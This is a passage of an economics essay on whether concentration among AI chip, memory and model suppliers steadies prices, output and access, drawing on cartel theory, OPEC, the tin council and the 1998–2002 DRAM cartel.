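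The same market shows that prices can be rigid without concentration. According to SemiAnalysis, a provider typically keeps its on-demand rate fixed as the share of its chips in use rises and falls, and changes it only when it has too many idle chips or none left. The posted price therefore stays flat for a long time and then jumps, as it did with Nebius' increase in October. For much of the time, a customer who couldn't get a chip would have seen no sign of the shortage in the list price. Carlton found the same pattern in concentrated industries, but here it occurs among many competing firms.

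Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose and then held while the rent on an H100 was falling. Its annual accounts show a margin of 57 percent for the year to January 2023, 73 percent for the following year and 75 percent for the year to January 2025. This means that its products went from selling for about 2.3 times their production cost to four times. Gross margin is only an indirect measure of prices, and Nvidia's also covers gaming cards and networking equipment, but the figures fit SemiAnalysis' observation that Nvidia had barely changed its chip prices.

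When chip prices hold steady but rental prices change, the company that buys the chips and rents them out bears the risk. The retail estimate for Meta's 350,000 processors works out at about $29,000 each. Rented at $4 an hour all year round, a chip at that price brings in about $35,000 a year and earns back its purchase price in ten months. At $1.70 an hour, it brings in about $15,000 a year and takes almost two years to do so. Both calculations leave out spending on electricity and buildings. Nvidia collects the same $29,000 in either case. In this sense the concentrated stage of the supply chain did have the steadier price, but that left its customers with larger swings in income.

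Large customers can avoid much of the swing in rental prices. According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers dominate four- and five-year rental contracts, which often cover tens of thousands of chips. They also renew their contracts for older clusters, which keeps those H100s and H200s off the market for other customers. The price swings therefore mostly affect smaller customers, who rent what is left.

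A market with many sellers can still depend heavily on one buyer. IT之家 reports that Anthropic provided almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and was due to pay it $3.1 billion a month from December. After early 2027, the agreement allows cancellation with 90 days' notice. Anthropic may give up 50,000 H200s, which could lower rents for other customers regardless of how many companies rent out chips.

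### Memory prices with three main producers

Memory is a better test of whether oligopoly steadies prices, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron sell most of it. Memory prices rose far more than rents did. In the first quarter of 2026 SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM to reach about four and five times their levels a year earlier. It later estimated that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. In September a batch of 64-gigabyte Samsung modules in a Shenzhen warehouse was priced at $3,170 per module, according to SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*.

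Memory prices can rise this much without a cartel, although the memory makers did run one from about 1998 to 2002. Suppose a server can earn $300,000 over its life and needs $10,000 worth of memory. Its owner would rather pay $50,000 for the memory than leave the server unfinished. If most buyers are in that position and the factories are already at full capacity, a small shortfall can multiply the price, because buyers won't go without memory until the price has risen a great deal. The producers gain from the shortage whether or not they planned it. The shortage could still last longer because there are only three of them, and each knows that a new factory will lower the price of everything it already sells.

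The increase also disrupted markets further down the supply chain. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by much more than their component costs had risen, because they expected memory prices to keep rising and wanted to protect their margins. Market power can also produce such a response with some kinds of demand, but SemiAnalysis's explanation is simpler. Some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects when they saw the new server prices, so fewer chips reached the rental market and rents rose further.

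A May edition of a16z's *Charts of the Week* (2026) reports that the big cloud companies now often sign five-year contracts for memory, and suggests that this could make the market less prone to boom and bust. Such contracts would help the companies that have them but could make shortages worse for other buyers. If contracts cover 80 of every 100 modules and output falls short by 5, the contracted buyers still get their 80, and the rest share 15 instead of 20, a quarter less than they expected. It is also hard to attribute the longer contracts to the small number of memory producers, because chip rental, which has many sellers, moved towards longer contracts during the same shortage.

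### What it costs to use a model

Developers charge business customers by the token, and during 2026 these prices moved in the opposite direction from rents. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes two indexes. An index from the payments company Ramp, which blends what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, fell. Silicon Data's index, which covers spending on tokens more widely, rose in the summer but had dropped sharply by November. The article attributes the declines to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic for market share.

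Maskin and Tirole's model of oligopoly allows for both steady prices and repeated undercutting, so it fits a price war between two leading firms better than the view that oligopoly keeps prices stable. The number of firms alone isn't enough to predict which pattern OpenAI and Anthropic will settle into.

Rising chip rents and falling token prices don't by themselves support Axios's conclusion that the economics of AI were getting worse, because the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour has also changed. According to SemiAnalysis, Blackwell chips running the most demanding models now produce 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation did a year ago. If the rent doubles while output rises thirtyfold, the chip cost of each token falls by 93 percent. Thirtyfold is probably close to a best case, and developers with older chips will have gained less. But even a threefold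 gain would more than offset a doubling of the rent.

Over a longer period, how fast AI has become cheaper depends on what one measures. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, 2025) tracked the price per token of whichever model was, at each date, the cheapest to reach a given score on a test. That price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. The price of matching the original GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

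Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much slower fall, by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. They counted the whole cost of running a test, including how many tokens the model used to answer. Newer models often use more tokens because they write out long reasoning before answering. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, while a new one charges $1 per million but needs 5,000. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the cost of an answer has only halved, from 1 cent to half a cent.

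The cost of a completed task may not fall even when the price per token does. Companies increasingly use agents, which carry out a task in many steps, checking and correcting their own work. Westenberg notes that an agent can use more computing on a single request than hundreds of chatbot prompts did in 2023. If it uses 300 times as many tokens at a fiftieth of the price, the bill is six times higher. The customer gets a finished program instead of a paragraph of advice, so this isn't inflation in the usual sense, but a company can spend more every month while every published price falls. SemiAnalysis was at one point spending on Anthropic's models at an annual rate of $10.95 million.

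The Epoch figures suit a company with a fixed job, such as sorting customer emails, that can switch to any model good enough to do it. Gundlach and colleagues' figures are closer to what that company would pay if the cheaper model also produces more text. Neither set of figures is much use for a software firm that always buys the newest model, because the product changes with every release.

### Free models as price competition

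Open-weight models push prices down largely through the companies that host them and charge for access. The hosts of a given model all offer the same product, so they compete mainly on price. The developer of a closed model can then charge little more than the hosting cost unless its model is better than the open ones.

Customers seem to be moving work to cheaper models. At a November conference of AI founders and investors, Newcomer heard several companies describe using open-weight models to save money, or switching models task by task according to how much intelligence each task needed. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Axios that the companies using AI most were also slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model can do a lot of the work. If a company paying $5 per million tokens moves 70 percent of its work to an open model at 50 cents, its average price drops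 to $1.85 without any change in list prices. An index of what customers spend per token can therefore fall a long way without a price war.

Scarce chips, however, weaken the pressure that open models put on prices. SemiAnalysis reports that margins were widening at Fireworks, Baseten and other companies that run models for customers, whereas one would expect them to narrow if open models had pushed hosting prices down to cost. When every host's data centres are full, none gains by undercutting the others. Sternstein's October figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, show closed models gaining a modest share of tokens in the latest week, although OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. Closed-model developers may be cutting prices partly to stop customers leaving. If so, open models could have a large effect on prices even with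 a small share of use.

### Separating concentration from demand and technical progress

Across these markets, fewer sellers did not reliably mean steadier prices. Judging by its margins and reports of its chip prices, Nvidia fits the idea that concentration steadies prices. Memory contradicts it, because memory prices swung much more with three producers than rental prices did with dozens of companies. There are also few leading model developers, and they cut prices throughout the autumn.

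These price changes don't show how concentration affects prices, partly because concentration barely changed while prices moved so much. The same three firms made most of the world's memory before and after the sixfold price rise. Dozens of companies were renting out H100s both when rents were falling and when they were rising. Since concentration stayed roughly constant, it can't explain why rents started rising in late 2025. It might explain how far they rose, but testing that would require a similar market with a different number of sellers and the same surge in demand.

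*a16z State of Markets II* (2026) reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter grew about 27-fold in a year. Supply couldn't keep up with demand, and as the earlier example with fixed capacity showed, the number of sellers is hardest to detect in prices during this kind of shortage.

The rapid fall in model prices is weak evidence of competition, because technical progress would make the price of a fixed capability fall quickly even if a single company sold every model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given result about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and including only open models to limit the effect of competition on margins. A monopolist would make the same savings and, if its demand curve were a straight line, would pass half of them on to customers. The reports of developers undercutting each other are better evidence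 of competition, because a monopolist would have no rivals to undercut.

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from China, where companies rent out both the H100 and the H800, a version that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules. In September, SMM found one-year H100 contracts in eastern China at 87,000 yuan a month per server, up from 85,000 at the start of the month. The H800 was renting for 69,000 yuan, 9 percent less than a long contract had cost in August. These are a few quotes from different regions, so the exact percentages mean little, but H100 prices rose while H800 prices fell in the same rental market within a few weeks. SMM attributes this to customers moving to faster chips.

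## How long do cartels hold prices and output steady?

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could charge what a monopolist would without merging, as long as none of them undercut the others. If they agreed to do this, they would be a cartel. If each held back without an agreement, only because it expected the others to respond to a price cut, economists would call it tacit collusion. In both cases, each firm could earn more this month by cutting its price a little, so the arrangement lasts only while the firms care enough about profits in later months.

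### The temptation to cheat

The monopolist in the earlier example sells 40 units at 60 and earns 1,600 per period. Suppose three equal firms share this market at the same price, each earning 533. If one firm cuts its price slightly, it takes all the customers and earns almost 1,600. The others notice, and from then on every firm sells at cost and makes no profit. The firm that cut its price gains about 1,067 once and loses 533 in every later period.

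Whether this pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar due one period from now. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, δ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If n firms share a monopoly profit of π, a loyal firm's earnings are worth

(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)]

and a cheat's are worth π. Loyalty therefore pays if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, the condition that Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derived for the European Commission. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Each extra firm leaves the others with less to lose from a price war and more to gain from taking their rivals' customers.

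If rivals take L periods to notice cheating, the cheat collects the whole profit in each of them, and the condition for the cartel to hold becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n. With three firms and two periods, δ must be at least 0.82, the square root of two-thirds. Equivalently, the cartel holds if the interest that builds up over those L periods is below 1/(n − 1), which is 50 percent for three firms and 11 percent for ten.

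| Firms | Lowest δ if rivals notice after one period | Longest undetected cheating the cartel survives, at 10 percent interest a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.3 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.3 years |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 years |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 years |

These figures make collusion look far too easy. Hardly any firm could take all of a rival's customers for four years without the rival noticing, so by these figures every industry with three or four firms could charge the monopoly price indefinitely. The basic model leaves out most of what breaks cartels up, and Ivaldi and colleagues add the missing factors one at a time for a pair of firms. If there is a 50 percent chance each period that an entrant will force the price down to cost, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If there is a 30 percent chance each period that a new product will wipe out both firms, it rises to 0.71, and at 50 percent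 no cartel is possible. A firm with lower costs than its partner is also harder to keep in the cartel, because it can still make money in a price war.

Growth has the opposite effect, provided that it doesn't attract entrants. If the market grows by 50 percent per period, the threshold falls to 0.33, because today's sales are small compared with tomorrow's. Both forces are strong in AI models. Two developers whose market doubles every year, but who have an even chance each year of losing it to a newcomer's better model, are back at 0.5. Memory makers face less risk of sudden displacement, so growth should help them more. (Developers considering whether to slow their research face a similar trade-off, though a rival's training run is harder to see than its price.)

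Large, infrequent orders also weaken a cartel, because a firm that cheats gains more at once and its rivals must wait longer to respond. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the American government, which buys vaccines in bulk for this reason. The five-year memory contracts that big cloud companies now sign could have the same effect. If every contract came up for renewal on the same day, a cheat would have five years before its rivals could respond, longer than the 4.3-year delay that a three-firm cartel can survive. In practice the contracts expire at different times, so rivals could retaliate when the next one comes up for renewal.

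### Secret discounts

How quickly rivals notice a price cut depends largely on who receives it. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated detecting secret price cuts as the central problem of any cartel. Suppose a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about a discount given to one customer. If the seller gives the discount to 100 customers, the rival has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of hearing about at least one. With 1,000 customers, it is almost certain to hear. A cartel can therefore maintain its price for small buyers even while its members secretly undercut each other for large ones.

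When a firm can't see a rival's prices, it has to infer a discount from the customers it loses. Some customers always leave for other reasons, so a careful cheat can go undetected. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers share 100 buyers, and 90 percent of buyers normally stay with their supplier. A firm that secretly cuts its price can raise its sales by about 50 percent before any single rival has grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals pool their information, the limit falls to about 29 percent. This helps explain why cartels so often exchange sales figures. Public bodies that open sealed bids in front of all the bidders are easy targets for a cartel because any undercutting is visible at once.

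American steel prices in 1939 loosely fit this account. Of eight steel products, cold-rolled strip had the least concentrated production, and its buyers paid on average 8.8 percent less than the list price. Structural shapes had the most concentrated production, and their buyers paid 3.2 percent less. (Stigler's sentence about these figures reverses the relationship.) The survey left out some of the largest customers, including a firm that bought over 2 percent of all hot- and cold-rolled sheet and refused to reveal its prices to protect its suppliers.

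AI hardware has some unusually large buyers, so a seller can win a great deal of business with one private discount. By Stigler's reasoning, chip and memory sellers would find it easier to hold a common price when selling to universities and start-ups than when selling to Microsoft or Google.

### Price wars that nobody started

When a cartel member loses sales, the cause may be another member's cheating or weak demand. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that can't tell the two apart. Its members agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they start a price war by all ceasing to restrict output for a fixed time, then restrict it again. In the model no member ever cheats, and low demand sets off the price wars. The members know this, but they have to fight anyway, because otherwise they could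 cheat without being punished.

Tirole's simplified version, which Ivaldi and colleagues set out, can be illustrated with numbers. Two firms share the profit of 1,600, δ is 0.9, and demand vanishes in one period out of ten. Each firm sees only its own sales. A one-period price war is too short to deter cheating, but a two-period war is enough. So the price stays at 60 for ten periods on average, drops to the cost of 20 for two, and goes back up. If demand vanishes in three periods out of ten, the wars have to last four periods, and the firms spend more than half their time in price wars. Competing sellers in the same market would charge 20 throughout. A cartel that is working as intended can therefore have a much less steady price than a competitive market.

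Green and Porter concluded from this that repeated collapses in price could be part of a cartel that lasts for decades. Regulators might mistake them for a series of failed attempts to form a cartel, and decide that competition is working and no one needs to intervene.

### Booms, slumps and full factories

Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) predicts that cartels struggle to keep prices up when demand is high, whereas in Green and Porter's model price wars break out when demand is low. Rotemberg and Saloner assume that firms can see how strong demand is before they set prices, and that they expect it to return to normal later. Cheating is therefore more tempting in a boom, because a firm that undercuts the others gains more than usual from the customers it takes but risks only average future profits.

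Suppose two firms with a discount factor δ of 0.55 share a market where demand in each period is equally likely to be 50 percent above or below its average. If demand were steady, they could hold the monopoly price, because that requires a δ of only 0.5, but holding it in a boom requires 0.6. The cartel can survive by lowering its price when demand is strong, which makes cheating less attractive. It charges 60 in the slump and only about 32 in the boom.

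In support, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, the working paper behind the article, cites price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both in periods of high demand. It also examines cement, which an economics textbook had used as an example of cartels breaking up in recessions. Cement prices moved against the business cycle, rising when the economy was weak.

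The argument assumes that a firm that cheats can supply all the customers it attracts. Staiger and Wolak (1992), in *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty*, modelled firms with limited capacity and found support for the older view that collusion is hardest to sustain in slumps. Firms have idle capacity in a slump, which they can use to take each other's customers. When they have a little, the result is a mild price war in which all firms cut prices by the same amount and keep their market shares, but when they have a lot, they undercut each other and their shares become unstable.

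Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, points out that a lack of spare capacity also makes it harder to punish a cheat. If every firm will be selling all it can produce next year, none can threaten to flood the market then. Fabra models demand that rises and falls in a predictable cycle. In the model, firms with very little capacity find a cartel hardest to sustain in the upswing. Firms with ample capacity find it hardest in the downswing, because the profits they would lose by cheating are already shrinking.

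In the AI hardware market of 2026, factory capacity matters more than the choice between these theories. Memory prices soared during a boom, whereas in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory a cartel lowers its price in one. Their theory depends on the temptation to undercut rivals, but the memory makers had no spare chips to sell to each other's customers. They also had little need for a cartel, since scarcity alone kept prices high. Green and Porter's theory fits no better, since it assumes an industry that stays much the same over time. Staiger and Wolak's is the most useful for what comes next, because it predicts that a cartel is most at risk when new factories open and demand is lower than expected.

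Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of price wars during booms concerns firms that were already restraining their prices. There is no sign that OpenAI and Anthropic were restraining theirs, so their price war is weak evidence for the theory, even though it took place while demand was surging. Stigler's problem of secret discounts applies to both hardware and models, whether or not demand is rising.

### How long cartels last

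*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels in many industries and found that they lasted about five years on average. Few cartels are close to that average, because many break up within a year and many others last much longer. Estimates also depend on the sample. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* gives an average of eight years for a set of international cartels from the 1990s.

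These figures come mostly from cartels that the authorities caught. The data exclude cartels that nobody discovered and those that never needed to meet. Stigler complained of a similar bias in 1964, noting that conspiracies are more likely to be reported if price-cutting destroys them.

Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) separates international cartels that competition authorities ended from those that collapsed because of cheating, disagreements or new entrants. The risk of ending for any reason rose significantly after 1995, when the authorities stepped up their efforts against cartels. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were much less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse without the authorities' intervention, which counts against Green and Porter's model, in which price wars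 keep the cartel alive. The finding suggests that real cartels survive by adjusting their agreements rather than by enforcing them, but it doesn't quite refute the model, since a cartel in serious trouble will both retaliate more and collapse sooner.

The evidence on patience (δ) is mixed. In the international sample, changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, however, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) studied more than 500 cartels prosecuted by the US government between 1961 and 2013 and found that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high. Both results broadly fit the basic condition. A company that may be bankrupt by next year has little reason to protect a cartel's profits for the year after, whatever the market interest rate.

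### Oil and the cost of idle wells

Five oil exporters founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960, but it didn't set formal output quotas until 1982. Many members exceeded theirs. Saudi Arabia offset the excess by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in August 1985. It then stopped doing so and raised production, and the price of oil fell from about $30 a barrel in late 1985 to about $10 the following summer.

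Spare oil capacity can steady the market when supply fails elsewhere. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the world lost more than 4 million barrels a day of supply. Saudi Arabia replaced about 3 million of them within months. The price of a barrel doubled to around $40 by October but was back near $20 early in 1991. In 2008, when producers had little spare capacity, the price reached $147 in July before falling below $40 in December.

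Pierru, Smith and Zamrik estimated in 2018 that OPEC's use of its spare capacity had reduced the volatility of oil prices, perhaps by as much as half. (Two of the three worked at a research centre backed by the Saudi state.) Their estimate concerns how well OPEC offset ordinary disturbances in supply and demand, but far larger price collapses followed OPEC's own decisions. In November 2014 OPEC refused to cut output, and the price of oil, which had been $115 a barrel that June, was below $30 by January 2016. In March 2020 Saudi Arabia and Russia, which had been coordinating output since 2016, fell out and threatened to flood the market as the pandemic was sharply reducing demand. Five weeks later they and their partners agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day.

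OPEC probably made small price swings smaller, but it added some very large ones. It has lasted because one member with low production costs and long-term plans has usually been willing to leave wells idle, and because sovereign states don't have to fear prosecution. Nobody in AI has an equally good reason to hold spare capacity, because computing time on an idle chip is lost and a better chip will arrive next year, whereas oil left in the ground can still be sold in ten years.

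### Tin and the price floor that ran out of money

From 1956 the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental body that included both producing and consuming countries, tried to keep the tin price within a band. The manager of its buffer stock bought metal when the price neared the floor and sold when it neared the ceiling, and the Council could also limit exports. The floor held for almost three decades, apart from a brief failure in 1958. The price rose above the ceiling several times in the 1960s and 1970s, when the manager ran out of tin to sell.

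In the early 1980s the manager faced the opposite problem, as drinks makers replaced tin-plated cans with aluminium ones. Members restricted their exports, but Brazil, which was outside the agreement, roughly tripled its output within a few years. The manager kept buying tin, increasingly with borrowed money and on forward contracts, until he ran out of funds on 24 October 1985. The London Metal Exchange suspended trading in tin, and within about six months the price had fallen from more than £8,000 a tonne to around £4,000. The Council owed banks and metal brokers about £900 million. The House of Lords ruled in 1989 that its member states were not liable for the debts, and the creditors settled the next year for about £180 million.

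The Council reduced price swings for a long time, particularly downward ones. But high prices encouraged outsiders to dig more mines, and the growing stockpile made the eventual fall in prices worse. The Council failed because of this new entry rather than because a member cheated. Nvidia's guarantee on the value of leased chips carries a similar danger. Nvidia has also promised a floor, though it isn't buying chips to support their price, and the promise would become expensive just when its sales were falling.

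### The memory cartel of 1998–2002

According to the European Commission, ten producers took part in the DRAM cartel at various times between July 1998 and June 2002. They had no stockpile or openly enforceable quotas, but they told one another what prices they were quoting to large computer makers such as Dell and Compaq. This directly addressed Stigler's problem, because secret discounts to these customers were the most tempting and the hardest to detect.

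The cartel didn't keep prices steady. A common type of memory chip sold for more than $10 in mid-2000 and roughly $1 in autumn 2001. By March 2002 its price had risen about fourfold. Demand for computers had slumped after the technology boom, factories had spare capacity, and Hynix, now SK hynix, was close to bankruptcy. A firm that close to bankruptcy has a very low δ. The cartel may have limited the fall or sped up the recovery, but prices still swung more than in most competitive markets.

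American prosecutors ended the DRAM memory chip cartel after the Justice Department opened an investigation in June 2002 and Micron cooperated in return for immunity. Samsung paid a fine of $300 million, Hynix $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine producers a total of €331 million. Competition law also applies to AI developers that agree to restrain one another.

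The basic condition requires a discount factor of at least 0.9 with ten firms, but only 0.67 with today's three main producers. The cartel's members had to exchange quotes in secret, whereas three firms might manage without any contact. While their factories are full, they have nothing to gain from restraint on prices, so any restraint is more likely to appear in how fast they build. A new memory factory is impossible to hide, but rivals may need two or three years to respond by building their own. At 10 percent interest, restraint among three firms can survive a delay of up to 4.3 years, so each could rationally hold back. CXMT is the obvious obstacle because, like Brazil in the 1980s, it is outside the group and expanding quickly, which makes restraint less profitable for the other three.

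## Do few suppliers keep output and access steady?

The memory makers have reason to build factories slowly, but their largest customers are building data centres faster than ever. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the plan stood at $720–740 billion at the end of October, and that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Not all of this spending is on AI, as about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending was outside its cloud business.

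These figures are consistent with the textbook prediction that firms with market power restrict output, because the prediction compares a firm's output with what competing firms would supply, not with its own output last year. In the earlier example, where each unit costs 20, suppose demand grows so that a rises from 100 to 200. The monopolist raises its output from 40 units to 90, while competing sellers would raise theirs from 80 to 180. The monopolist's output more than doubles but is still half the competitive level. With four sellers, the same model predicts output only a fifth below the competitive level, a gap that would be very hard to detect in a market growing this fast.

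### Are suppliers holding back?

A better test is whether suppliers are leaving profitable capacity unbuilt, and the cloud companies show little sign of it. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Companies trying to keep prices high by restricting output would not run down their cash to add capacity. Microsoft did cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* attributes this to outside companies delivering GPU capacity late that Microsoft had contracted to rent.

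Capacity may be growing more slowly than spending, because some of the money goes on higher prices. If memory made up 5 percent of a server's cost and memory prices rose sixfold, the server would cost 25 percent more, so 84 percent more spending would buy only 47 percent more servers. Newer chips do more work per dollar, however, so capacity can grow faster than the number of servers. Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, reports that Microsoft added 24 data centres in the third quarter and 31 in the quarter before, and that sales at Azure, its cloud business, rose 48 percent year on year. Both figures suggest rapid growth, though data centres differ enormously in size and sales depend on prices as well as volume.

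If anyone is restricting output, it is more likely to be the foundries and memory makers. Their motives are hard to judge from outside, because a memory maker that adds capacity slowly may be protecting its prices or may fear another price collapse like the one in 2001.

### Building ahead of demand

Spence in 1977 and Dixit in 1980 showed that an established firm may build more capacity than it otherwise would to keep rivals out. With the same demand line (a = 100) and a cost of 30 per unit, all spent on equipment in advance, a monopolist with no fear of entry would build 35 units, charge 65 and earn 1,225. A newcomer that could set itself up for 225 would then add 17.5 units, and the price would fall to 47.5. The newcomer would earn about 81 after its setup cost, while the monopolist's profit would fall to about 613. If the monopolist instead builds 40 units from the start, the newcomer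 can at best break even, so it stays away. The price is then 60 and the monopolist earns 1,200, which is 25 less than it would earn with no threat of entry but about 600 more than if the newcomer had entered.

The threat is credible because the monopolist has already paid for the equipment and would run all of it even if the newcomer entered the market. Customers benefit too, since they get 40 units instead of 35. Competing sellers, however, would supply 70.

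The wish to deter newcomers doesn't seem to explain much of the AI boom. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, so the established companies' spending did not keep it out. Advance purchases might do more to discourage newcomers. Fitzgerald reports that Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Whatever Google's motive, newcomers can't buy the supplies it has reserved. Vipra and Korinek list securing scarce assets early among the advantages of leading AI developers.

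Fear of losing the lead is a more convincing explanation. Suppose a cloud company is deciding whether to build a data centre for a customer that may not need it. If the building stands empty, the company loses $10 billion. If the customer comes and the company has nothing to offer, a rival wins a contract worth $40 billion in profit. It pays to build if the chance that the customer comes is above 20 percent. But several companies may make this calculation about the same customer, and only one will win the contract, so together they can build far too much.

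This kind of competition makes output grow quickly but not necessarily steadily. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), but their shareholders may not allow it. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day after its October results. When four companies make most of the investment, a cut by one of them matters a great deal. Amazon accounts for about 30 percent of the four companies' plan for 2026, so halving its spending would cut the total by about 15 percent.

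### Rationing at a steady price

When demand outgrows capacity, a supplier can raise its price or decide who goes without. In the earlier example, a monopolist with 40 units kept its price at 60 after a had risen to 120, and orders for 20 units went unfilled. The buyers who want a unit at 60 value it at anything from 60 to 120, or 90 on average. If the supplier chooses among them at random, the 40 units are worth 3,600 to the buyers who get them. At a price of 80, the same units would go to the buyers who value them most, at 100 on average, and be worth 4,000. (Value here means willingness to pay, so a university might prefer to take its chances at the lower price.)

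When capacity is short, suppliers rarely choose at random whom to serve first. In July 2026, Microsoft executives told Business Insider that computing capacity was so short that the company served Copilot, its own AI assistant, before Azure's customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, adds that Microsoft's cloud sales quotas were rising by 30 percent at the same time. As with chip rentals, list prices need not reflect the shortage. Microsoft was also waiting for chips, because the late GPU contracts delayed some of its expected capacity until the first half of 2027.

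AI developers also ration through usage limits. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model after a suspension in June 2026, subscribers on several plans could use it for at most half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. After that they had to pay with usage credits. If a developer halves what a $100 subscription allows, it doubles the price of each answer without changing the published price.

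Some customers experience shortages as service errors. Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* mentions users' complaints about an "overloaded" error that was reportedly becoming more frequent. Anthropic had blamed some earlier outages on demand exceeding its computing capacity. As with memory, long contracts shift this kind of shortage onto customers without them.

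### One supplier or ten

Even a supplier with ample capacity breaks down occasionally. Suppose one market has ten suppliers that each serve a tenth of it, and another has a single supplier. Each supplier is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and the ten fail independently of one another.

| Over a year | One supplier | Ten independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of service lost | 1 percent | 1 percent |
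| Time with some service lost | 88 hours | about 840 hours |
| Time with at least half lost | 88 hours | less than a second |
| Time with everything lost | 88 hours | practically none |

The average loss is the same with one supplier or ten, although with ten, something is broken much more often. But total outages happen regularly only with a single supplier. A customer that depends on one of the ten still loses service for 88 hours a year, so it benefits from the other nine only if it can switch. If it could switch between two independent suppliers, it would be without service for less than an hour a year.

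### Technical outages

In July 2026 Microsoft introduced a software defect into its network gateways, the servers that direct traffic to its email service. The defect did no visible harm for more than three months. On 12 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, nearly 14 percent of the gateways' capacity was offline, they had recently begun carrying traffic from the chat service Teams, and American use was at its daily peak. Some servers froze, and Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to others, which then froze too. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent were unresponsive.

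The outage lasted almost 24 hours. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports disruption in 74 countries and territories, and Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites an estimate of $300–500 million in insured losses. Some Copilot features stopped working. Many requests failed in the tool that lets Anthropic's models read customers' Microsoft mail and calendars, and OpenAI's equivalent also returned errors. One defect in an email gateway could therefore have disrupted a customer's AI services from all three companies.

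Model developers also have outages. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records almost three hours of errors on 24 August, affecting Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and other models at once. A customer using one of these models as a backup for another would have had little protection.

Concentration helps to explain why each of these breakdowns affected so many people, but it did not cause them. CityNews points out that the failures of October and November, which also affected a Google data centre in London and the American air traffic network, look unrelated.

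### Withdrawal of access

A supplier can also cut off a working service. On 12 June 2026 the American government, citing national security, imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The controls barred foreign nationals in the United States or abroad from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

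Customers could use other models in the meantime, including older ones from Anthropic. But having several suppliers protects customers less against government action than against technical faults. If ten developers were all American, a single order from the US government could stop all of them.

OpenAI gave a longer warning when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, which makes a coding tool. It announced the decision on 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. That gave Cursor eleven weeks to move its users to other developers' models, which is inconvenient but possible. If OpenAI had been the only developer in the market, Cursor would have had no other models to offer them.

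### Shocks to chip production

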